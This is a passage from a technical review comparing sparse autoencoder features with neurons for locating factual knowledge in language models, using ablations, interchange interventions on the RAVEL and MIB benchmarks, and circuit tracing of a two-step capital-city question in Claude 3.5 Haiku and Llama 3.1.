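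Across seven full-depth combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. Individual effects were often small. For proper nouns, the category closest to the subjects of facts, the average reduction was 0.07, which lowers the token's odds by about 7%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average reduction was larger for numbers, at 0.52.

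The effect of removing a feature also depended on its depth. In the Gemma-2 2B dictionaries, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers reduced its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. In the Gemma models, early removals disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did. If the features and neurons selected for a fact tend to lie at different depths, removing them would cause different drops even if both were equally good units. Comparing features and neurons from the same layers would remove this confound from the comparison in *The Knowledge Microscope*.

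Cho and colleagues tested whether removing a feature for a word makes the model less likely to predict that word, which is much simpler than testing whether the model can still recall a fact. A "Paris" feature could be necessary for predicting "Paris" and still have little influence on which country the model predicts Paris is in. Hoang and colleagues found that the effects of removing features linked to a city's country usually spanned several directions in the output rather than one.

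An ablation can also miss a direction that matters, because setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already at zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known features and looked for SAE directions that matched them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matching features never activated when the corresponding property was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded SAE.

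Superposition can make steering with a feature change the output where ablating it has no effect, even when the SAE is well trained. Suppose a network represents two properties by opposite directions, d and −d, and the SAE has a feature only for d. A similarity score that ignores the sign matches this feature to both properties. But the feature's activation can't be negative, so it stays at zero when the second property is present, and ablating it changes nothing. Pushing the state along the direction can still change the output.

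Bal also checked 83 concepts in GPT-2 small and found a closely matching feature for seven of them. One of those seven features was causally inert, but the sample is too small to estimate how common this problem is in language models. A null result from ablation should therefore come with a check that the feature was active.

### Redundant features

Several features in a dictionary may point in nearly the same direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes feature sharding, where an SAE splits one direction into several features that activate in different contexts. For example, a dictionary for Pythia-160M has one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". Among feature pairs with similar directions, 21.5% activated at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature activated mostly where the other was also active.

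When two similar features are active together, removing one leaves part of the direction in place, so each feature looks less important than the whole direction. When they are active in separate contexts, removing one may erase the information for one wording of a fact but not for others. In that case, features could behave like the neurons for different wordings in Chen and Cao's earlier results.

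Cho and colleagues measured one form of redundancy by reading the state of the same layer through the model's output matrix. They counted a token as recovered if its average rank after ablation was no more than twice its original rank. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2 models, 62% to 71% of tokens recovered, compared with 96% to 98% for Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-based models. The two collections cover different models, so the gap isn't due solely to how the dictionaries were trained. Gemma Scope's recovery rate for Gemma-3 1B was also high, at 91%.

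This recovery happens at the layer of the ablation, before any later component can compensate, so the rest of the state still points towards the token. To test how much an answer depends on information that several features share, an experimenter would have to remove those features together.

### Self-repair and the strength of an ablation

Later components can also make up for a switched-off unit, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this effect in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge factual statements true or false, and each statement was paired with one that differed only in the attribute it asserted.

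In each model, setting one or two MLP neurons to the values they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between right and wrong answers. Individual neurons can therefore have large causal effects on a task involving facts, although these neurons help express the model's judgment of whether a statement is true and don't store the facts themselves.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the strength of the intervention and measured the response of later units. They describe the contribution E of a later unit to the verdict by a straight line:

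E = own + γλ

When λ is 1, the first neuron has its normal activation. At 0, its activation is halfway between its values on the two statements, and at −1 it has its value on the partner statement. The constant "own" is what the later unit contributes at the halfway point, and γ is that unit's response to the signal. If γ is negative, the later unit opposes the signal even without an intervention.

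The researchers tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But the result suggests that an apparent repair can be the removal of opposition that existed before the ablation. Suppose a unit adds 5 points to an answer's logit and later counterweights subtract 2 points in response. Removing the unit also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3 points. A small drop can therefore mean either that the unit contributes little or that later units offset its contribution.

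The same work shows why setting a unit to zero is not a standard dose. If a is the unit's activation on the current input, m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner input, and v is the value the experimenter gives it, then

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. This is a stronger intervention than swapping in the partner's value, which gives λ = −1. If the activations are 3 and −3, zero is the midpoint, so λ = 0. If a sparse feature's activation is 3 on one statement and the feature is inactive on the other, setting it to zero is the same as a swap, so λ = −1.

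Chen and colleagues set both features and neurons to zero, so the two interventions may differ in strength. Sparse features are often zero anyway, but setting a neuron to zero can be too weak or too strong an intervention. Which way this biases the comparison depends on the neurons' normal activations. Replacing the activations of both features and neurons with their values on matched prompts would make the interventions comparable.

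Self-repair also makes the importance of a unit depend on which other units are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup components by removing the main circuit for a task and then looking for components that have become important. For example, if either of two units is enough to produce "Italy" after a question about the Colosseum, removing one has no effect, but removing both eliminates the answer. An experimenter who tests units one at a time would miss both, whether they are neurons or features.

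## Interchange interventions: changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the rest

Interchange interventions are a more direct test than ablations of whether a unit carries a particular attribute. If certain units carry the country a city is in, copying their values from "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city" to "Paris" in "Paris is in the country of" should change the model's answer from "France" to "Japan".

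The same swap should leave the other attributes of Paris unchanged. Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", the model should still answer "Europe". An answer of "Asia" would mean that the units carry more than the country. Either half of the test is easy to pass alone. Copying the whole state from Tokyo would produce "Japan", but it would also change the continent to "Asia". Copying nothing would preserve "Europe" and leave the country as "France".

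Features have done much worse on this test than in the ablations of *The Knowledge Microscope*. In most comparisons, they separated attributes no better than residual coordinates and worse than directions trained to separate them.

### Causal abstraction

The test comes from causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with a simpler model of how it might work. For cities, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model that looks up a city's country, continent and language, identifies which one is needed to answer the prompt, and outputs it. Each attribute is a variable. If the country variable takes its value from Tokyo, the simple model outputs Japan as the country of Paris, while its answers about the continent and language of Paris stay the same. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the language model and checks whether the two models give the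 same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of prompt pairs on which they agree.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) note in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that this measure uses only the simple model's answers, not its internal steps. But the choice of simple model matters, because it determines which answers count as correct. The simple model for cities looks up each attribute separately. A language model might instead retrieve "Japan" and infer "Asia" from it. Swapping the country before that inference would change both the country and continent answers, and the test would count this as a failure even if the researcher had found the right units.

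### RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built the benchmark that most of this work uses. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, the benchmark measures how often a swap changes that attribute to the new entity's value (Cause) and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged (Isolation):

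Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

The tests generally use only facts that the model states correctly, so leaving the model unchanged gives an Isolation of 100%, a Cause near zero and a Disentangle score of about 50. A score somewhat above 50 out of 100 is therefore only a small improvement on doing nothing.

### Masks and rotations

Someone has to choose which units to swap. One method, differential binary masking, learns the choice from examples. It gives each unit i a number mᵢ and mixes the unit's values on the base prompt (Paris) and the source prompt (Tokyo):

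new value = (1 − s(mᵢ/T)) × base value + s(mᵢ/T) × source value

The function s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the mᵢ values to produce the desired answers while gradually lowering T, which pushes each s(mᵢ/T) towards 0 (keep the unit) or 1 (swap it). The units can be residual coordinates, SAE features or anything else that can be converted back into an activation vector. A featuriser is a function that converts activations into such units.

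A mask can only select among the units it is applied to. Suppose a state has two coordinates, with the country represented along (0.71, 0.71) and the continent along (0.71, −0.71). If Paris has a value of +1 along each direction, its state is (1.41, 0), and if Tokyo has −1 along each, its state is (−1.41, 0). Copying the first coordinate from Tokyo's state into Paris's changes both attributes, and copying the second changes neither, so no mask over the coordinates can change only the country.

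Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this problem by learning the directions as well. It learns a matrix A whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, and swaps only the part of the state that lies along them:

h_new = h_base + AᵀA(h_source − h_base)

In the example, A would have the single row (0.71, 0.71). The new state would be (0, −1.41), which has Tokyo's country and Paris's continent. DAS is supervised because training it requires the desired answer for every swap, whereas an SAE learns its features without attribute labels. Researchers therefore use DAS's performance as an upper estimate of how well an SAE might do.

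Huang and colleagues compared these methods in Llama2-7B on entities held out from training. SAE features scored 48.6, masked coordinates 52.2 and DAS 56.5. A version of DAS trained on both Cause and Isolation scored 60.1. It scored 65.6 when the entities had appeared in training and only the prompt wordings were new. The higher score suggests that some of what DAS learns is specific to the training entities.

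The SAE did no better than leaving the model alone, but this was a weak test of SAEs. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 sentences per entity type and selected features using a linear classifier, which can pick features that correlate with an attribute even if the model doesn't use them. By contrast, they trained the masks for the coordinates on the effects of the swaps.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude affected each other, but language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, so the cause may be how the model organises the facts.

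### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied the same kind of learned mask to SAE features as to coordinates. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with one-token names for which the model gave the correct country and continent, which left 40 cities. Pairing each city with all 40, including itself, gave 1,600 swaps for the country and 1,600 for the continent. They used 20% of these 3,200 swaps for testing.

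They tested four public SAEs on the residual stream: one from OpenAI, two from Apollo Research and one from the researcher Joseph Bloom. The results for swapping the country at layer 1, in percent, were:

| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Residual coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 |
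| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |

At layer 5, DAS again scored 94, compared with 73 for the coordinates, 70 for the OpenAI SAE, 64 for the Bloom SAE and 44 for both Apollo SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger concluded that only the OpenAI SAE could compete with the coordinates, which they call neurons, and that none of the SAEs came close to DAS.

The best SAE matched the coordinates at layer 1 by changing about 1.5% of its features, while the mask for the coordinates changed 89%. Most of this difference comes from the sparsity that the SAE's training imposed, since 97.7% of its features were inactive and the mask changed about 70% of the active ones. A small set of units is easier to inspect, but this makes the difference a weaker argument for features. The percentages also exaggerate the gap because an SAE has far more units. In a dictionary of 30,000 features,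 1.5% would be 450 features, compared with about 680 of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates.

Neither mask isolated the country, which is a more serious problem. When Paris is paired with another European city, even copying the whole state leaves the continent correct. If a little under half the pairs share a continent, copying the whole state would change the country every time and keep the continent a little under half the time, much as the coordinates did.

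The results for swapping the continent fit the same explanation. The mask changed only 12% of the coordinates in that swap, which kept the country right 97% of the time and produced the new continent 48% of the time. Swapping nothing would do about as well. The OpenAI SAE's results were nearly the same, at 97% and 49%. A score of 71 or 73 may therefore represent very little separation, and the small number of features changed doesn't show that the SAE has compact units for countries. Such a small set would be much better evidence for features if it had scored close to DAS's 94.

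Part of the other SAEs' poor performance came from reconstruction error. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 state with its reconstruction, without swapping any features, the model retained 95% of its knowledge of the cities with the OpenAI SAE but only 56% with the Bloom SAE. An SAE can't transfer the country if its reconstruction loses it, so the Bloom SAE's 49% success at changing the country may reflect missing information as much as entangled features. With the second Apollo SAE, the model retained only 1% of its knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that SAE's 86% success at changing the country.

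### Larger models

*MIB* repeated the comparison in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It tested three attributes of cities and again learned a mask for each type of unit. Half of the prompts asked about the swapped attribute and half asked about another, so an intervention that changed nothing would again score about 50, or more if many of the paired cities share an attribute. The table gives the accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

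| Model and attribute | DAS | Masked coordinates | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
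| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

On average, SAE features did slightly worse than coordinates for every attribute in both models. At the best layer in Gemma-2, the two were level on continents and languages, and SAE features were clearly behind only on countries, scoring 56 to the coordinates' 65. The results support Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features were no better than coordinates, but they don't show that SAE features were much worse.

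Even DAS scored low on countries, averaging 57 and 58. There are many more countries than continents, so producing the right new one is harder. The scores could also be low because the model infers the continent or language partly from the country. Changing the country would then change the other attributes too, while changing the continent could leave the country alone. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because both effects would lower the same score.

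One team later improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions to it during training, for the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on *MIB*. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a simple nonlinearity raised the averages in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. A small neural network gave almost the same results. These improvements widened the gap between SAE features and the best supervised method to between 17 and 20 points.

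But a flexible featuriser might compute the attribute itself instead of finding where the model represents it. Given only a vector that identifies Tokyo, a powerful enough network could learn that Tokyo is in Japan and write the result in a form the model responds to. Arad and colleagues call for further controls for this reason. The simpler version did as well as the neural network on RAVEL, so the network's extra flexibility isn't needed to explain the gain, but the simpler version could still have the same problem.

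Muratore and Mathis (2026) use linear directions, but they take the target answers from the model's own responses instead of an answer key. To study which country a city is in, for example, an experimenter would list the possible countries and specify that the swap should give Paris the probabilities the model assigns to them for Tokyo. On the *MIB* benchmark, this performed about as well as the usual supervised training with the same amount of data. It can also be used to study facts the model gets wrong, which most tests leave out. Gemma-2 answered only 70.5% of *MIB*'s prompts about cities correctly, and Llama-3.1 66.5%.

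In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) question whether single directions are the right unit. They divide the activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which activations vary. Like an SAE, their method learns without labels. In tests of how well units isolate known variables, it outperformed large SAEs, beat masked coordinates in five of eight cases and was often competitive with DAS. If these results hold up, SAE features may perform poorly partly because they describe every activation with one global list of directions, and not only because they are learned without supervision.

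### Better dictionaries

Defenders of features can reply that these results concern particular dictionaries, and that dictionaries have been improving. Chaudhary and Geiger's results give this some support, since the best of their four SAEs used a newer design that keeps only the most active features and reconstructs activations better at a given level of sparsity.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compares over 200 SAEs. Its version of RAVEL uses cities and Nobel laureates and learns masks from 7,000 examples. In Gemma-2 2B, every newer design tested outperformed the original ReLU SAE on this measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together in nested dictionaries, did best at the usual levels of sparsity.

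SAE features may do worse partly because of a problem called feature absorption. Every city in India is also in Asia, so an SAE that activates both an "India" feature and an "Asia" feature for Mumbai incurs a sparsity penalty for each. It can reduce the penalty by having the "India" feature also represent Asia and activating the "Asia" feature only for cities in other Asian countries. Swapping the "India" feature would then change both the country and the continent, even if the model itself represents them separately.

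However, reducing absorption doesn't always improve separation. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training constraint that reduces both absorption and the splitting of one feature into several, but its RAVEL scores were about the same as the unmodified SAE's. Absorption may therefore explain only part of the problem.

When Mueller and colleagues swapped features, they kept the reconstruction error of the original activation, so only the chosen features changed. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score could drop if the error contains some of the information about Paris that the swap is supposed to replace. Leaving the error out gives the dictionary more control over the answer, but it also removes a part of the model's state that the dictionary doesn't explain.

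Recent scores on the *SAEBench* version are still well below the supervised ceiling of 0.87. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reported 0.717 for a new SAE trained at the same layer. Doing nothing would score about 0.5, so both are a little more than halfway from there to the ceiling. The new SAE was trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of the amount in *SAEBench*, so the similar scores don't show that progress has stopped.

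Chanin also found that the Disentangle score varied little when the same SAE was tested again, with a standard deviation of 0.001. It was one of the few measures that could detect the small differences between similar SAEs. But no one can check the score against a model whose true features are known, because RAVEL needs a language model that has learned real facts. A reliable increase in the score shows that a dictionary is getting better at separating the chosen attributes, but it may not be getting closer to the model's own features.

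The dictionary that separates facts best may not be the easiest to interpret. RAVEL scores in *SAEBench* were best with more than 400 active features per token, whereas most work on SAEs uses 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues found that people often understand features better when fewer are active.

### What the swapped units stand for

The success of DAS shows that an experimenter can find directions that change one attribute with less effect on the others. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions as units, because DAS searches for any directions that produce the desired answers. Muratore and Mathis cite earlier work in which a subspace that was supposed to represent a concept changed a model's output through a pathway unrelated to that concept. Tests on new entities make such accidental solutions less likely but can't rule them out.

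DAS also doesn't identify individual features within the subspace it finds. If R is any rotation of the learned directions among themselves, replacing A with RA leaves the intervention unchanged, because

(RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA

For RAVEL, Mueller and colleagues gave DAS an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions, or 288 in Gemma-2 2B. The swaps are the same however that subspace is divided into perpendicular directions. DAS can therefore show roughly where the model represents the country, but unlike an SAE, it doesn't provide a list of units that someone could inspect one by one. An SAE whose features span the same subspace could match DAS and also show something about how the subspace is organised.

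These experiments also don't compare features with MLP neurons. In *MIB*, "neuron" means a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity, and the units in the RAVEL tests are residual coordinates. The results therefore don't directly contradict *The Knowledge Microscope*, which compared features with MLP neurons. They are still unfavourable to SAEs, whose features should have easily beaten units as arbitrary as residual coordinates. But MLP neurons might do better than either, as circuits built from them suggest. Testing this would probably require swapping neurons in several layers at once, because each MLP writes only part of what the residual stream contains at the city's name.

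## Circuit tracing: following a factual answer through features and through neurons

An interchange intervention can show that certain units carry a city's country, but it doesn't show how a model gets from one fact to another. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model might retrieve the two facts in turn, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out which, by following the answer back through the units that contributed to it. They have traced the Dallas question through features in one model and through neurons in another, and the two circuits look much alike.

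### Replacing the MLPs with features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the feature-based method at Anthropic. They use a cross-layer transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature reads the input of one MLP layer and writes to the output of the same layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. If xⱼ is the residual stream at layer j, the feature activations at that layer and the reconstructed MLP output are

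aⱼ = JumpReLU(Eⱼxⱼ)

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼa₁ + D₂ⱼa₂ + … + Dⱼⱼaⱼ

Here Eⱼ is the encoder at layer j, and D₁ⱼ is the decoder from the features of layer 1 to the output of layer j. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

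Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's about 50% of the time on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers study individual prompts with a *local replacement model*, which adds each layer's reconstruction error back in. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position reads from every other) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

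With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and an *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt, added up over all paths that don't pass through another feature. If a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has strength 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input.

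Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trail that leads back to an error node ends there. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes", because no automatic method they tried was good enough. They need some grouping because the features are often narrower than the step they belong to. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

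### The Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin". A parallel path runs from features for the word "capital", through "say a capital" features, which promote capital cities, to "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps here, though it also uses a shortcut.

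Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it output answers that weren't capitals. The intervention method automatically produces some of the effects on other features, so the researchers put more weight on changes in Haiku's answer.

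In the most informative test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the "Texas" features only reflected the topic of the prompt, because the swap produced a specific new answer rather than just disrupting the old one.

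The swap resembles an interchange intervention, but the experimenters adjusted its strength instead of copying exact values, and sometimes had to increase it for replacements that weren't US states. Like the Cause half of RAVEL's score, the test doesn't show whether other facts about Dallas would have stayed the same.

### What the feature graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A common problem is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the right option was "(B) 1945". In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The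 graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters, as with features that distinguish known from unknown entities.

Cross-layer features can also simplify a computation too much. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but some of the steps they leave out may be real. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these interactions. If the original model retrieves the country through them, the simpler graph misrepresents the process.

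The features aren't always specific either. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball". One path from "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, while another from the name promoted basketball and suppressed football. These paths fit Chughtai and colleagues' account of answers as sums of separate contributions. But some features in the Michael Jordan group were polysemantic, including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

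### Measuring a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons, after setting all neurons below an activation threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on the paper's measures of interpretability and reconstruction. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest comparison would instead apply the same gradient-based tracing directly to the neurons. A threshold on activation can discard a weakly active neuron that has a large effect on the answer.

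To compare units more directly, they looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of m survived. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact:

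faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

The word in brackets names the units that keep their normal activations. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every unit set to its average activation. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 1.4 with only the units outside the circuit intact, completeness is 0.1.

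Both measures are needed because a model may have backups. If either of two groups of neurons is enough for the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which reveals that the model can do without it. (Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness score" for something else, a measure of how much of a graph comes from features instead of errors.)

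### Two changes to the neuron baseline

Arora and colleagues first replaced coordinates of the MLP output with actual MLP neurons, which accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier. The output coordinates with the highest attribution scores were concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly across the model.

When the researchers chose units by integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes here and can give noisy estimates. The second change was to replace it with relevance patching (RelP), which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues did. RelP runs the model normally but uses four rules to simplify the gradient.

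- Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats this divisor as a constant.
- Attention adds up vectors from different positions with different weights. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- SiLU, the nonlinearity of the gate, multiplies its input g by a number s between 0 and 1 that depends on g. RelP treats s as a constant.
- A gated neuron multiplies the gate by a second input u. RelP halves the gradient that passes through this product.

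The last rule, called the half rule, prevents double counting. With s held constant, the neuron's activation is h = s × g × u. Suppose s is 1, g is 3 and u is 2, so h is 6. The gradient of h is 2 with respect to g and 3 with respect to u. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the activation. The half rule halves this total, bringing it back to 6. Without it, attribution would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

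The score of a unit v is then

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, and the derivative follows the simplified rules. One backward pass is enough to score every unit. If no matching prompt is available, the method uses v(x) alone in place of the difference. The approximations affect only which units enter the circuit, since the researchers computed faithfulness and completeness in the original model.

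Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model also fixes attention patterns and normalisation. RelP applies the same idea to the original neurons, so it needs no trained dictionary and produces no reconstruction errors. But neither method explains how attention patterns form, so a neuron graph for the World War II question would also fail to show why the model attended to the right option.

### Small circuits for grammar

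With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four types of sentence. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because a neuron at two token positions counted as two units. Circuits of SAE features were about equally small. Experiments with integrated gradients in Gemma-2 2B and 9B also favored MLP neurons over MLP outputs, and the width of the SAEs made little difference.

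However, the comparison covers only the number of units. A circuit also includes the connections between them, which were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. One neuron in this circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task, but another is positive for the English word "it" and negative for assorted Russian nouns and pronouns. The results show that neurons can be as compact a unit as SAE features for controlling this behaviour, but not that they are as interpretable.

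### The Dallas question in Llama

Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons by their contribution to the model's five highest logits and kept those responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset, because these are always active and so are of little use for explaining any particular task. This left 257 neurons.

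From these they hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. The descriptions came from an earlier project, in which one language model wrote 20 candidates per neuron and a second tested how well each predicted the neuron's activation. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that match the ones in Haiku.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
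| State | 6 | The word in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups to expect and chose 9% of the neurons based on their descriptions. Some labels are also too narrow. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and a neuron that promotes words ending in "un" could contribute to many answers besides "Austin".

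The steering experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". The changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing "Texas" led the model to name the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, the results show what a group can do at some strength, but not how much it contributes at its normal activation.

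### One neuron on fifty questions

A circuit traced on one question might not generalise, so Arora and colleagues tested the most important "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of the same type. This neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, has the description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most examples, steering this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

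This is a large effect for a single neuron. By comparison, switching off about four knowledge neurons in BERT lowered the probability of an answer by 29% on average. Neuron 8079 has the same effect for other states, so it can't be where the model stores the capital of Texas. It seems to carry the relation, or the type of answer required. If the model answers "Texas" without this neuron, the first step from Dallas to Texas must have succeeded.

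The same distinction applies to Haiku. Swapping "Texas" for "California" shows that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, but not how the weights turn "Texas" into "Austin". Google DeepMind's researchers tried to break this kind of lookup into meaningful steps for athletes and failed. Both circuits show how the results of lookups are connected, but much of what happens inside each lookup remains unexplained.

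### From grammar to facts

Arora and colleagues' grammar experiments compare neurons and SAE features in the same model using the same metrics, but their Dallas experiment doesn't. Nobody traced the 50 questions through a transcoder for Llama, and the paper gives steering results for the capitals instead of faithfulness and completeness. Haiku and Llama also differ in size and training, so similar diagrams from the two models can't show which unit gives the smaller or more accurate circuit.

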